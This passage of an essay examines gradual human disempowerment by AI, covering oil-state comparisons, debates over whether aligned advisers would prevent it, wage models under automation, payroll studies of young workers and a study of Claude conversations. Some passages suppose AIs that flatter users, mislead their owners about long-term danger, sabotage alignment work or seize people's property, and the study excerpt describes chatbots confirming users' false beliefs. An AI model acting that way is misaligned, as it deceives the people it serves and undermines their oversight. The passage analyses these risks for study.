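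Most published studies report a political resource curse, but other credible work has found no effect, an effect only under certain conditions or, in a minority of cases, a benefit. The curse may have begun only after the oil price rises of the 1970s.

Norway is the standard counterexample. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, calls it the rare major oil exporter that has won praise for avoiding the resource curse. Its study of Statoil, the national oil company, describes a messy political process in which a robust system of government reined in the company at a few key moments. In *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, Listhaug (2005) explains that the country used state institutions to bring oil wealth under political control. The government took a large part in production and designed its taxes to secure a large share of the income.

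Norway's success wasn't automatic. *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources*, from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), quotes a researcher who saw early signs of corruption there under powerful figures in the security sector, much as in Russia. Norway later took a very different path. The researcher says open public debate gives Western democracies in general an advantage.

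Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, which gives some hope to countries that already have strong institutions when AI arrives. But Norwegians' work was still needed after oil made their government rich. They kept their jobs, paid taxes and could strike, so their example doesn't show that citizens can keep control of a state that has no economic use for them.

The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because AI might replace the police and oil can't. The ruler of an oil state still has to pay human soldiers, who may change sides. But oil hasn't taken power from these rulers, who have often kept it at their citizens' expense. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that most people would lose influence, but not Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that everyone would.

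### Whether people would resist

Jedlička makes the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues as to Kasirzadeh, that people would organise and fight back. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for discussing open conflict only in passing and for assuming that automated security forces would hold off any revolution.

Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also cites American screenwriters, who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines two political blocs, one of people who depend on AI companies for their living and another of people who have lost work or independence because of AI.

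He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. The "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen in all three.

These examples also show that the timing of resistance matters. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking was often only briefly effective, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen those in power. He also accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues fear. His criticism makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it does not show that people would win.

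Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the point about national differences, arguing that a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. The most powerful economies could then be the ones whose citizens have the least influence. That would take time, however, and a large market such as the European Union could do a good deal to resist the competitive pressure in the meantime.

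### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

A more direct objection is that truthful AI advisers would warn people what was happening. Christiano and Shulman also raised this objection against the production web. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the main AI companies could lose power if they had such advisers. There are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach and enforce agreements. Even if competition became ferocious, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates fought, then take control of the winnings.

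The critic thinks that all people losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as AI leading to an extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The critic also thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, since people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might see the danger and still fail to agree. Cooperation creates gains, but there is often no obviously fair way to divide them. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, which would pressure the others to do the same. Organisations that wait for people to think may also be too slow to survive, as Critch argued about board meetings.

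Another commenter observed that an AI serving people's wishes will also serve their wish not to hear bad news. If half the relevant officials let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. A sceptic answered that self-interest would be enough without a treaty, because shareholders and board members want to keep their own power and would vote accordingly.

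In his own reply, Kulveit says he expects governments and large companies to align their AIs with the institution, not with the individuals who run it. He thinks prime ministers and chief executives already serve their institutions more than they direct them. If a government's AIs served the state in general, human officials might end up approving decisions that they had no real power to change. If the AIs instead served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship.

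This answers the claim that alignment would leave present arrangements intact. The critic can still ask why officials wouldn't notice and change the AIs' instructions, or why AIs that served the state wouldn't protect its people, since doing so is one of its formal goals. Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in detail how the last powerful people would lose control.

The critic tried to supply a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. People who let AIs act freely get ahead of those who don't, and come to believe that AIs are entitled to use some resources for their own purposes, even if those purposes are worthless. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. Truthful AIs remain on sale, but most people dismiss their warnings as insults. Cautious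 investors keep some control for a while, but their numbers shrink.

The critic found this more convincing than expected. However, the AIs in it are misaligned, even though they don't seek power. They pursue aims that their owners don't share and mislead their owners about the future.

The critic also doubts that such a half-aligned state would last. Like Shulman, the critic expects people with fairly well-aligned AIs to use them to build better-aligned ones. Badly aligned AIs might sabotage the work, but then the standard argument about power-seeking would apply. Between these cases, AIs might do poor work on alignment without hiding it, but people would probably notice.

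### What the argument says about misalignment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be disempowered even if no AI seeks power and AIs don't coordinate against people. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent this, though they don't say it is unnecessary. One co-author says he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes an AI takeover more likely.

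When the critic wrote that the convincing versions depend on misalignment or leave some people in power, Kulveit asked what "aligned" meant. He thinks everyone could still lose power if it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. He agrees that the convincing versions involve misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The critic accepted the first definition and still disagreed, so the dispute is also about whether institutions would override the people who run them, even when those people had honest and capable AI to help them.

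Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AIs make and what share of GDP AI produces. Researchers have also begun to look for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots. Governments could limit AI ownership of property or require human oversight of critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

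Another proposal is to create AI delegates that represent ordinary people and can keep up with the AIs of companies and governments. These delegates would have to be aligned with the people they represent.

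## Whether human work would lose its value

The argument about bargaining power assumes that employers will eventually have no use for human workers. Comparative advantage is a standard economic reason to doubt this. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This is a good reason to think that people could still find useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on.

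### A cook and a computer

Suppose an AI that runs a robot kitchen can produce 100 reports or 10 meals in an hour of computing, and a person can produce one report or one meal in an hour. The AI is better at both jobs, but each meal it makes takes the place of ten reports it could have written, while a meal made by the person takes the place of only one. The person should therefore cook. If she wrote a report and left the meal to the AI, there would be the same number of meals but nine fewer reports.

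Her pay has a ceiling, however, because an employer can replace an hour of her cooking with 0.1 hours of computing and won't pay her more than that computing costs. If computing costs $2 an hour, she can earn at most $0.20 an hour. If it costs $200, she can earn up to $20 for the same cooking. Scarce computing protects her wage because the people who own computers have more valuable uses for them than cooking.

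More efficient AI would reduce her maximum wage again. If the next system made 100 meals an hour, an employer could replace an hour of her work with 0.01 hours of computing, so she could earn at most $2 an hour even if computing cost $200 an hour.

A wage of $0.20 an hour would be a problem for her because some of the things she needs wouldn't be equally cheap. An hour of her work would still pay for an hour of restaurant cooking, which would also cost $0.20. But a meal also needs ingredients, which depend on land and energy. If the ingredients cost $1, a meal that takes an hour to cook would cost $1.20, and she would have to work six hours to buy it. If computing cost $200 an hour and the ingredients still cost $1, the meal would cost $21, and she would have to work 63 minutes.

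In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff compares workers to horses. A century ago, 25 million horses worked for their keep. Fewer than 7 million remain, and almost none work. Horses could still pull carts after the combustion engine arrived, and comparative advantage applied to them as much as to anyone, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

### Unemployment or conflict

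In an online dispute about AI risk, a writer argued that AI is an existential danger because of technological unemployment. The writer reasoned that societies encourage people to thrive as workers because workers produce things of value. On this view, if people remained competitive, AIs would trade with them, or at worst enslave them, and would have no reason to kill them or let them starve.

A critic replied that this confuses unemployment with conflict. People might keep their jobs even if AIs were better at everything, and people without jobs can be well off, as many retired people are. The critic thought the danger was that AIs would want what people own, and that powerful AIs would find it easier to take things than to buy them.

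The cook's case helps separate the two claims. Suppose she works 2,000 hours a year and lives on land and energy that would be worth $10,000 a year to the AIs. If computing costs $200 an hour, her work saves them up to $40,000 a year, so even AIs that cared nothing for her would have a reason to keep her alive, though perhaps as a slave. If computing costs $2 an hour, her work saves them only $400 a year, and they would gain $9,600 a year by getting rid of her. So the writer is right that useful work offers some protection against AIs that take what they want.

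But the AIs can gain that $9,600 only by breaking the law. If they respect her property, she can rent it to them for $10,000 a year, which is 25 times what she would earn cooking at $0.20 an hour. So the critic is right that falling wages alone wouldn't wipe out people who own land or other capital.

However, most people own very little. Another participant said that the poorest 55 percent of the world's population own about 1 percent of its capital. A cook without land would need charity or government support to survive on $400 a year, even if every AI obeyed the law. The critic answered that an existential catastrophe requires nearly everyone to die or lose power. Mass poverty could still be a terrible outcome of another kind.

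The writer also questioned whether property would remain secure. Police would need AI to keep up with criminals who used it, so property rights would depend on the police's AI being aligned. Unemployment and conflict would then be connected after all, because people who couldn't live on their wages would have to rely on property, which misaligned AIs could take.

### When wages would fall

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied worker-replacing technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). A machine that does exactly what a worker does has the same effect as adding another worker. If the amount of other capital stays the same, wages fall and the owners of that capital earn more. Total output rises, so a government could in principle tax the winners and leave everyone better off, though whether it would do so is a political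 question.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examined how wages would change during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in their simulations leaves no task that only people can do. They model work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines gradually taking over harder ones. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment in capital that complements the remaining human tasks, which tends to raise wages.

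Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In the business-as-usual case, output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages and capital income rise roughly together. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, machines take over a large share of tasks in a burst and wages collapse. Automation then slows, investment catches up and wages start growing again.

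An example with invented numbers shows how wages can rise or fall. A factory makes a product in ten steps. It has five workers and a stock of machines, and each worker or machine can complete one step a day. Workers can do any step, but machines can do only some.

| Stage | Steps only people can do | Machines | Products per day | Daily wage, in products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
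| Rapid automation | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| More investment | 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Full automation | 0 | 50 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

At first, the five workers limit output to one product a day and most of the machines stand idle. Employers compete for the scarce workers, so wages take up the full value of the output. Engineers then automate four more steps. There are now too few machines to do every step they could do, so workers do some of those steps. No employer will pay a worker more than a machine earns, so wages halve even though output more than doubles.

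After the owners buy 30 more machines, workers are scarce again and each worker makes one extra product possible a day, so wages rise tenfold. Then engineers automate the last step, and wages fall back to 0.1 even though output has gone up. Real factories are more flexible than this, which would soften the swings. Still, wages are highest just before full automation, so rising wages wouldn't be good evidence that workers were safe.

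The outcome depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are and how quickly AI improves. Korinek and Suh choose both of these by assumption, so their simulations can't predict which case will occur.

### Pay in a world with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computing can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the set-up that Restrepo uses, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

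human work + (computing ÷ α)

where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. In the cooking example, α is 0.1 hours. Computing is limited, so using it for one job means giving up another.

As computing grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages move towards a ceiling, which is the value that the computing needed to replace a person would have in its other uses. Output comes to depend on the total of computing and human work, and because computing drives its growth, labour's share of income tends to zero.

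Suppose people work a billion hours a year, and each hour replaces 0.1 hours of computing. Their work is then equivalent to 100 million hours of computing. If the world's computers run for 900 million hours a year, people do a tenth of the work and receive a tenth of the income. If computing grows to 99.9 billion hours, people's share of the income falls to a thousandth, although their hourly wage is still worth 0.1 hours of computing.

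Workers could therefore earn decent pay even if the labour share were close to zero. The cook could earn $20 an hour in either case if computing were worth $200. Her political influence might still shrink along with her share of the economy, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an old argument about people and ants. A being much more capable than people might still trade with them, because its time has other uses. But the gains from trade could be tiny. If an ant's work could replace only a billionth of an hour of computing, nobody would offer the ant much for it.

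Korinek has since worked with the growth economist Charles Jones and others on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute that models how AI could affect the American economy by 2030. In the model, AI automates a growing part of cognitive work, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations.

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8 percent and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent, roughly what the median American adult surveyed expected. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15 percent a year, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

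Even in the extreme scenario, workers as a group needn't become poorer. If their share of the economy fell from 60 to 45 percent, their total income would recover once the economy had grown by a third, which takes just over two years at 15 percent a year. The unemployed could still lose a great deal while the total recovered.

### Firms that dismiss their own customers

In the models so far, falling wages don't stop the economy from growing. In two others, automation harms the economy that pays for it.

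Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would keep dismissing workers even if they could all see that they were losing customers, because each firm keeps the full saving from its own layoffs but bears only part of the lost sales.

Suppose seven firms compete in an industry, and each pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. These are the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100. A firm that replaces its worker with AI saves $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of her pay through a new job or benefits and loses the other $70. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that dismissed her loses only $5 of this, and its six competitors lose the other $30.

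AI also gets harder to introduce as a firm automates more of its work. Suppose the cost of adding it to the next task rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm then automates until that cost reaches $65, which is its $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms acted together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35 percent. In general, the gap is

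ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k

where ℓ is the sales the industry loses per automated task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss. The gap grows with the number of firms, so more competition makes the problem worse.

With these numbers, automation still raises each firm's profit by about $1.60 per original job. If the firms had stopped at 35 percent, the gain would have been about $6.10.

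The result is worse if AI costs nothing to introduce, workers spend all their wages in the industry, and those who are dismissed recover none of their lost income. Full automation then saves $70 per job and costs the industry $100 in sales, so every firm loses $30 per job. Each firm still automates, even if it foresees this loss, because holding back would leave it with the lost sales from other firms' layoffs and none of the savings. The loyal AIs that managed farms in the earlier example faced the same problem with their shared water reserve.

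Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies:

- **Universal basic income and a tax on profits** don't change how much firms automate. They change how much money people and firms have, but not what a firm gains by automating one more task.
- **Retraining and giving workers shares** reduce the gap, because displaced workers have more to spend.
- **Agreements between firms** break down, because each firm gains by cheating.
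- **A tax on each automated task** closes the gap if it equals the sales that competitors lose. In the example, a $30 tax would make each firm stop at 35 percent.

The tax could pay for retraining, and it could shrink as more displaced workers found good jobs. If they found better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy for automation would make sense. To collect the tax, officials would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms might avoid it by moving the work to a country without it.

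The paper's main weakness is that it covers only one industry, and in the basic version owners spend none of their profits there. In a whole economy, an owner who spends the savings from layoffs on a new data centre pays builders and electricians, who then have more to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap narrows if owners spend some of their profits in the industry. They also argue that including more industries would make the problem larger, because workers dismissed in one would buy less from all the others. This is true only if workers cut their spending by more than owners increase theirs.

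They describe a vulnerability, not a current crisis, and say layoffs haven't been large or fast enough to produce the falling profits their theory predicts. They also accept that lower prices could benefit consumers in ways their calculation of profits and wages leaves out.

### Workers who compete with old code

Kotlikoff worries that workers would stop saving. He developed this concern with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs in *Robots Are Us*, a paper that first appeared in 2015. In their model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Young people either write code or become priests, who stand for workers that machines can't replace. Firms make goods with code and physical capital, and the capital comes from the savings of the young.

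An invention that makes code last longer starts a boom. Firms want more coders, so coders' wages rise. Some priests change profession, and the rest earn more because they have less competition. The young save more, and the extra capital raises output further.

But the old code keeps working. As it accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new code, and young coders find themselves competing with programs written by people who have retired or died. Kotlikoff's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could keep beating people indefinitely without any new code.

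Lower wages then reduce saving. As an invented example, suppose young workers save half their pay. If pay starts at $100,000, rises to $140,000 in the boom and then drops to $60,000, each worker's savings go from $50,000 to $70,000 and then $30,000. The economy ends up with less capital than it had before the invention. If this loss outweighs the benefit of better code, output is permanently lower, and later generations are worse off than if nobody had improved the code.

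The conclusion of *Robots Are Us* depends heavily on the assumption that older people spend everything and leave nothing to their children. Kotlikoff contrasts the paper with a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which families pass their wealth on and only people can invent new tasks. He thinks most people don't care enough about future generations to behave like those families, and that AI can already help invent things. He also says that journals have repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural, and that economists don't yet know the right way to model these changes.

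*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) drops the assumption that investment depends on workers. In its model, the owners of capital and AI also save, and at some point their savings are enough to pay for all further automation. Edhan and Hellman call this breakaway. Suppose an automation programme needs $30 billion of investment a year and owners save 40 percent of their income. If the owners earn $50 billion, they save $20 billion, and workers have to supply the other $10 billion. Once their income reaches $100 billion, the owners save $40 billion and no longer need the workers' savings.

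An automated economy could therefore keep growing after most people stopped earning enough to save. Automation can bring breakaway closer even if it slightly reduces output, as long as it shifts enough income to owners. This makes the collapse in *Robots Are Us* less likely but doesn't help workers, who could lose both their jobs and their role as savers.

Edhan and Hellman also find that average pay in the remaining human jobs can stay steady or rise while the number of those jobs falls. If a country has 100 workers who earn $50,000 each and later has 40 who earn $60,000 each, average pay has risen by a fifth, but total pay has fallen by more than half.

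### Jobs that AI might leave to people

All these models depend on how much work AI can take over, and there are good reasons to think some would remain for people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that limit overall output "weak links". People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. If AI eliminates eight hours of a ten-hour project, the remaining two hours still limit a worker to five times her previous output.

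Jones expects weak links to slow the effects of AI without preventing them. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year, though this may take decades.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, gives a more pessimistic estimate of the gains. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity in all three would raise total output by only 20 percent. The columnist expects AI to have little effect on productivity in childcare, elderly care, construction or hospitality. Yet the columnist's research group estimates that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable to automation. Both estimates could be true if AI replaced many workers without producing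 much more than they did, which would be particularly bad for workers.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* concludes that workers should hope AI is much better than people at the jobs it takes. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers put people out of work without making goods much cheaper. Far better machines would lower prices a lot and make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the article's factory example, wages are highest when there are plenty of machines and people still control one essential step. But the article doesn't assume that AI replaces all human labour in the near or medium term, and in the factory example the benefit disappears when engineers automate the last step.

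Restrepo expects human work to continue for a different reason. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks much of today's work may never be worth automating, because computing could go to more important problems, such as reducing existential risks. People would keep these jobs even though AI could do them, because the work would be unimportant to growth. Their pay would still have a ceiling, since an employer could always use computing to do the work instead.

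Customers who prefer human workers could keep the price of a machine's work from capping wages. If diners will pay $30 for a meal because a person cooked and served it, the cook's wage is less limited by the price of a robot's meal. This preference might support a lot of work in care, teaching, sport and the arts. But customers who live on wages can buy these services only while they are earning. If most income goes to the owners of capital, the number of these jobs depends on how many human cooks and teachers the owners want.

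### Living on capital

People could also live on capital instead of wages. A household that needs $50,000 a year could get it from $1 million invested at 5 percent. If automation raised the return to 10 percent, $500,000 would be enough. A government could support households with no savings by taxing the owners of capital or giving everyone shares in an investment fund.

In these models, AI is a cheaper way to do a task, a stock of code or a quantity of computing, and its owners receive whatever it earns. None of the models includes a misaligned AI, so wages could collapse even if developers had solved intent alignment. Wages might also collapse without anyone going hungry, if enough people owned capital or could tax it.

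## What jobs data and usage studies show

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the clearest change in American employment that economists have linked to AI has affected people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found it in payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could automate their tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives were in the most exposed group, while stock clerks and home health aides were in less exposed ones. They then followed the same firms month by month and compared people of the same age in different groups.

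The August 2026 update (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs had 89 by the end and the others had 110. The headline finding is this gap of 19 percent, measured relative to the 110.

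The headline gap of 19 percent is higher than earlier estimates partly because the method changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put the gap at 13 percent in its first version and 16 percent in its November 2025 version, both after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent figure doesn't include that adjustment. Without it, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six suggested by comparing 19 percent with the first version's 13 percent.

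In its monthly update of 21 October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that job losses among young workers in occupations exposed to AI had deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. Over the past year, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 5.4 percent for women aged 22 to 25 and by 3.1 percent for men of the same age. But it also fell by 3.6 percent for young women in the least exposed fifth, so something other than AI must also be reducing their employment.

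### What the payroll study can support

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment rose by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth. Experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as those in other jobs.

Employment of young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them. Departures also fell, at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as elsewhere. Base pay changed little. The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This difference is the best evidence in the study that AI played a part, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

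Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give three reasons for caution:

- **Education.** In a comparison of the most and least exposed fifths, young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points. Allowing for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves this to 9. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case education is part of how AI does the damage.
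- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. By late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position, so the later decline isn't just the end of the boom, but these occupations were already behaving unusually before ChatGPT.
- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration.

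The 19 percent figure therefore describes ADP's larger, stable clients well, but it does not measure AI's effect on young Americans. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that this overlap has misled researchers. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring became much weaker after accounting for remote work. Remote work is a plausible explanation because new employees learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, and a manager who can't offer that may prefer someone who already knows the job.

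Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York similarly attribute 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The Harvard economist David Deming told the broadcaster OPB that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026).

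Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat Lambert and Schindler's analysis with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. In their own comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 to 15 points. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by role.

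Deming's point about timing is strong against the claim that AI started the decline, but weaker against the claim that AI has since prolonged it. A later analysis by the Stanford team, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that with the fullest set of controls the losses became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier losses probably had other causes. Remote work may also have made automation easier. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that machines could read. If so, it may not make much sense to divide the blame exactly between remote work and AI.

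Results from other countries are also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. In Germany, another team found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment, and mainly blamed the recession.

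### Why unemployment shows little effect

Unemployment among young American graduates has risen since the pandemic, but Fairlie and Wu (2026), as summarised by Rost and Stephany, found no significant increase for recent graduates relative to other groups. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also suggests that AI has had only a slight effect on overall unemployment so far.

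These results can be consistent with the payroll study because they measure something different. Suppose 100 graduates hope to become programmers and firms hire only 80 of them. If twelve of the others become sales managers and eight go back to university, employment of young programmers is 20 percent lower than it might have been, yet none of the 100 is unemployed. The San Francisco Fed's summary gives this explanation some support, since it attributes the decline in young people's employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, and little of it to layoffs.

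EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen for young people without degrees as well as for graduates. But some jobs that don't require a degree are also exposed to AI, including some clerical and customer service work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs in this group.

### How many firms use AI

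The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent said they did, according to Employ America, a research group. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Bureau changed the question in November 2025, so part of any difference between older and newer figures may come from the wording.

Adoption surveys count a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails the same as one that has automated its accounts department, so adoption rates are a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared American states by how heavily people used Claude. Employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19 percent, and least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with AI reducing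 hiring, although states with many Claude users differ in other ways too.

In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and presented each with one of two situations, chosen at random. In both, the firm had a lasting need for more people, but the tasks were either standard and clearly structured or required judgement and knowledge of the firm. Managers given the tasks requiring judgement were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, and thought human oversight was slightly more important.

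Before the experiment, managers expected on average that AI would lead them to hire fewer juniors over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced people. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experience would rise. Managers' expectations aren't hiring decisions, but they suggest that AI may not simply shift jobs from young workers to older ones.

### From jobs to income

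The argument about bargaining power depends more on who receives the income from production than on the number of jobs. People in their early twenties do too little of the total work for their job losses to change the distribution of income much. They held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of those jobs were in exposed occupations. Even if AI had caused the whole 19 percent gap, the missing jobs would be less than 1 percent of the sample's initial employment. If all the missing wages became profit, a labour share of 60 percent would fall by about half a percentage point, or by less if young workers earn below-average pay.

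By comparison, in the extreme scenario Korinek and his co-authors modelled, the labour share falls to 45 percent by 2030. A decline that large would be much stronger evidence that people were losing economic importance than any figure for graduate hiring.

But the labour share doesn't measure who receives the rest of national income. Suppose it falls to 45 percent in two countries. In one, a public fund owns most AI companies and pays every citizen the same dividend. In the other, a few thousand families own them. People in the first country have lost much of the leverage that came from their work, but they still have an income and perhaps a vote on how the fund is run. Most people in the second have neither wages nor dividends. To tell these cases apart, economists would need to track who owns AI companies and how much of the government's revenue still comes from taxes on pay.

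The payroll study can't settle this because it measures base salary and leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most. A programmer paid partly in shares may be receiving income from AI that the study doesn't count.

### Disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer, at the time, and their co-author Raymond Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

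They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. They mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely shows all three of these things. An AI creates severe potential for the first kind, for example, when it confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him. Potential for the second kind arises when people leave moral judgements to the AI, and for the third when they let it make personal decisions and write the messages that carry them out.

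One version of Claude discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
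| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 of the first kind. In some cases where harm seems to have followed, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

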